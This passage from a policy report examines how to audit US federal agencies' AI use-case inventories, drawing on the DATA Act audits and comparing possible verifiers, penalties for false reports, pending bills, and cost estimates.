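The figures for 2017 come from GAO, those for 2019 from HSToday's *OIGs Reported That Quality of Agency-Submitted Data Varied, and Most Recommended Improvements*, and those for 2021 from GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022).

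It's hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. GAO warned that the 2021 results were not directly comparable with earlier ones because the methods and data standards had changed. Federal News Network's *How well are agencies actually complying with the DATA Act?* reports that Sean Moulton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had also worried about a change of method between rounds. Any real improvement may simply have come from agencies getting used to the new system.

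The ratings also made the data sound more accurate than they were. In 2019, data rated "high" quality could have an error rate of up to 20%, according to GAO's *Contains a Treasure Trove of Information, But How Reliable Is It?* (2020). In 2021, accuracy error rates were 5% or less at 26 of the 56 agencies with results, but above 30% at 10. An audit of AI inventories should publish error rates instead of ratings such as "high."

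The audits led to at least one improvement. In 2019, inspectors general found that agencies were interpreting the definition of a contract's start date differently, and the Treasury and OMB clarified it the following March. An audit of a single agency could not have shown that the problem was government-wide. Auditors of AI inventories would probably find that agencies also differ on what counts as "sufficient" monitoring.

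In the first round of audits, some inspectors general tested samples and others tested every transaction, so GAO couldn't calculate an error rate for the whole government. Auditors of agencies' AI reports should draw one government-wide sample, using the same method everywhere, and let individual agencies add to it.

Sampling submitted data also misses agencies that submit nothing. GAO found that 49 of 152 federal entities had reported no spending under the pandemic relief laws, although 25 of the 49 accounted for about $5 billion of that spending, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. MeriTalk reported that neither OMB nor the Treasury was clearly responsible for deciding which agencies had to report. GAO asked Congress to give OMB that responsibility.

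Spending reports are also easier to check than AI inventories. An auditor can compare reported totals with the agency's accounts, but no ledger records every AI system. Purchased systems would be easier to trace if each inventory entry included the contract number, as the spending records do.

The cost of the audits is harder to estimate. A group of nearly 230 people from 53 inspectors general's offices wrote the common method. Some of them may have spent months on the audits and others only days, and several offices hired accounting firms. Checking a contract's date takes minutes, while repeating a test of an AI system could take weeks, so AI audits on the same budget would need much smaller samples.

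The law required only three rounds. In March 2022, GAO asked Congress to make the audits a continuing duty.

### Who should do the checking

No existing office has everything the job requires:

| Verifier | Independence | Access | Skill | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Weak, because it also promotes AI and answers to the same president | Sees unpublished entries and can ask for more | Knows the rules, but would need people to test systems | Congress, through OMB's budget |
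| Inspectors general | Legally independent, but the president can remove them | Broad legal rights, which agencies sometimes dispute | Strong on audits, limited on AI | Congress, through each office's budget |
| GAO | Works for Congress | Broad legal rights, but agencies sometimes refuse | Strong on audits, with some AI specialists | Congress |
| A government technical body | Depends on who runs it | Would need new legal rights | Potentially the best | Congress |
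| Outside firms | Weak if the agency chooses them | Depends on the contract and security clearances | Varies | Should be a central fund |

OMB is the easiest choice because it already collects the reports. But its director, Vought, wrote the memorandum that tells agencies to speed up their use of AI, so a finding of widespread false reports would also embarrass OMB. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty First Century* quotes him calling GAO, an outside auditor, "something that shouldn't exist".

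GAO is further from the president's control, but it still depends on agencies for records. Agencies withheld records from GAO's September 2026 audit of data protection, and two challenged its authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Inspectors general are probably the best choice to lead verification, because they work inside the agencies and have already done sample audits using a common method. Their main problem is staffing. The average inspector general's office at a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and the offices are producing fewer reports, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). If they took on this work without more funding, they would have to do fewer other audits.

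AI could save auditors some time. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaires from its inspections of health facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). A similar tool could compare hundreds of contracts with an inventory. It would be less useful for watching caseworkers or getting records an agency refuses to release.

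A small technical body could run the tests that inspectors general can't, but it might be hard to staff from within the government. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025, and that the administration cut whole technology teams, including the AI Corps at Homeland Security. Outside firms could fill the gap. Agencies should never choose the firm that tests their own system, so the technical body would have to assign firms to systems at random and pay them from a central fund, as was done with the regulator's auditors in Gujarat under the new rules.

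The best arrangement is therefore probably for inspectors general to draw the sample and collect the records, for the technical body to repeat the tests, and for GAO to check both by redoing some of their work.

### What should follow a false report

Being caught in a false report has to cost an agency more than honest reporting would have. If auditors checked 56 of the 445 systems each year and caught every false attestation, an agency that filed one would have about a 13% chance of being caught in a given year. If skipping the safeguards saved the agency $200,000, getting caught would have to cost it about $1.6 million to make honesty worthwhile.

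Fines would only move public money around, but these consequences could be costly enough:

- The agency must publish a correction within 30 days and name the official who approved the original answer.
- If an important safeguard is missing, the agency must stop using the system until the inspector general confirms that it's in place.
- Auditors check twice as many of that agency's systems the next year.
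- After repeated false reports, the agency loses the power to label its own systems or grant waivers.

OMB could impose most of these by changing its memorandum, but inspectors general and GAO can't order an agency to stop using a system. Congress could strengthen the second consequence by withholding funds for any system that fails an audit until the agency fixes it, which would be more targeted than a general budget cut.

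Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. An official who expects trouble for admitting that a safeguard is missing may answer "yes" anyway and hope that auditors pick another system. To avoid this, an agency that admits the gap before auditors draw the sample could get 90 days to finish the safeguard, with a person checking every decision in the meantime. It would get no extra time if it waited until auditors found the problem. Agencies could also have one year to correct old entries without penalty.

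Auditors should treat honest disagreements differently from false statements. If an auditor disagrees with an agency about whether a score is a "principal basis" for decisions, the agency should only have to correct the system's label. Reporting a test that never took place is much more serious. Auditors will sometimes struggle to tell whether an official lied or just relied on a vendor's assurance, but in either case the agency should stop using the system if its safeguards are missing.

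Mackler reports that the immigration benefits agency expanded a tool that flags asylum applications nationwide before anyone had approved the required privacy assessment. She argues that the government could suspend systems that lack a completed, public assessment under existing law. But as with OMB's AI rules, the agency would have to enforce the suspension against itself.

### Checking sensitive systems

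Agencies can let auditors examine sensitive systems without disclosing those systems to the public. For example, GAO worked from the IRS's full internal list but published a supplement with details of only the 57 uses it could make public. Auditors with the right clearances could include withheld systems in the random sample and publish only the totals, such as "we checked 12 withheld systems and found two false attestations".

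Auditors should also check agencies' reasons for secrecy. As Mackler points out, Homeland Security decides for itself which of its systems are too sensitive to disclose. Auditors could review a random sample of withheld entries to see whether each reason meets OMB's rules. Congressional committees could receive the details privately.

Even a total can reveal secret information if an agency has only one or two secret systems, so auditors might have to combine small agencies' results. The public would have to trust the auditors, since outsiders couldn't repeat their work, but that is still better than trusting the agency alone. For national security systems, which OMB's memorandum doesn't cover, Congress would first have to decide which safeguards the auditors should look for.

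### Bills in Congress and existing powers

The bills introduced in 2026 that address agency AI inventories mostly ask for more self-reporting. The *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and send Congress a plan within 45 days. The plan would have to define who collects and publishes AI use cases and how the agency documents its decisions. That would address the confusion behind the agency's unpublished 2024 inventory, but the bill would not require anyone to check the next inventory against other records.

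A second bill would require the SBA to report to Congress every year on its AI, including the technology's benefits and risks. The House Small Business Committee approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*. Representative Brad Finstad, one of its sponsors, called it a "commonsense oversight measure". An annual report would give Congress a reason to ask questions, but the SBA would still write the report itself.

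Congress is considering tougher checks for private companies. The FRONTIER Act would introduce audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Lawmakers have also proposed a national review board for cybersecurity and AI, along with safeguards for federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board that investigates failures could uncover false reports, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

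Existing powers could provide some of the verification needed. Inspectors general can already audit their agencies' inventories, and GAO can compare results across agencies. OMB can demand an agency's written reasons for a label and could add a field for test reports when it next updates its reporting form. OMB and the inspectors general's council also write the questions for yearly security evaluations, and could probably add some about whether an agency knows which of its systems contain AI.

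But these powers don't require anyone to check a random sample every year. The simplest fix would be to copy the DATA Act's audit requirement into the law that created the inventory. Congress should leave out the limit of three audit rounds and require one government-wide sample.

### A minimal package and a fuller one

Under a minimal package, OMB would require agencies to attach evidence to every "yes", and inspectors general would check a sample large enough to detect a serious problem. A fuller package would also estimate how common each kind of error is and test many more systems directly. These staffing figures are rough, and rest on guesses about how long each task takes:

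| Task each year | Minimal package | Fuller package |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence for high-impact systems (6 weeks of work each) | 56 systems | 207 systems |
| Repeat agencies' tests (12 weeks each) | 10 systems | 56 systems |
| Label systems again (3 days each, split between two reviewers) | 200 systems | 500 systems |
| Search 24 large agencies for unlisted systems | 8 weeks each | 24 weeks each |
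| Have GAO repeat some of the auditors' checks (6 weeks each) | None | 21 systems |
| Full-time staff, with a fifth added for management | About 20 | About 80 |

At $200,000 a person, including overhead, the minimal package would cost about $4 million a year and the fuller one about $16 million, not counting the time agencies' own staff would spend.

These estimates could easily be too low, since GAO's AI audits have taken much longer. Six weeks per system is realistic only if auditors ask the same few questions every time and agencies hand over their records promptly. If each task took twice as long, the minimal package would need about 40 people.

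OMB and the inspectors general could start the minimal package without a new law if they could spare the staff. The fuller package would need money from Congress, legal access for the technical body and consequences that agencies couldn't waive for themselves. Congress could wait for the results of the first sample of 56 before deciding whether to fund the fuller package. If careful auditors found no false attestations, the true rate would probably be below 5%, and the auditors could spend more time searching for unlisted systems. If they found five or six, it would be worth paying for the larger sample to learn how widespread the problem is.
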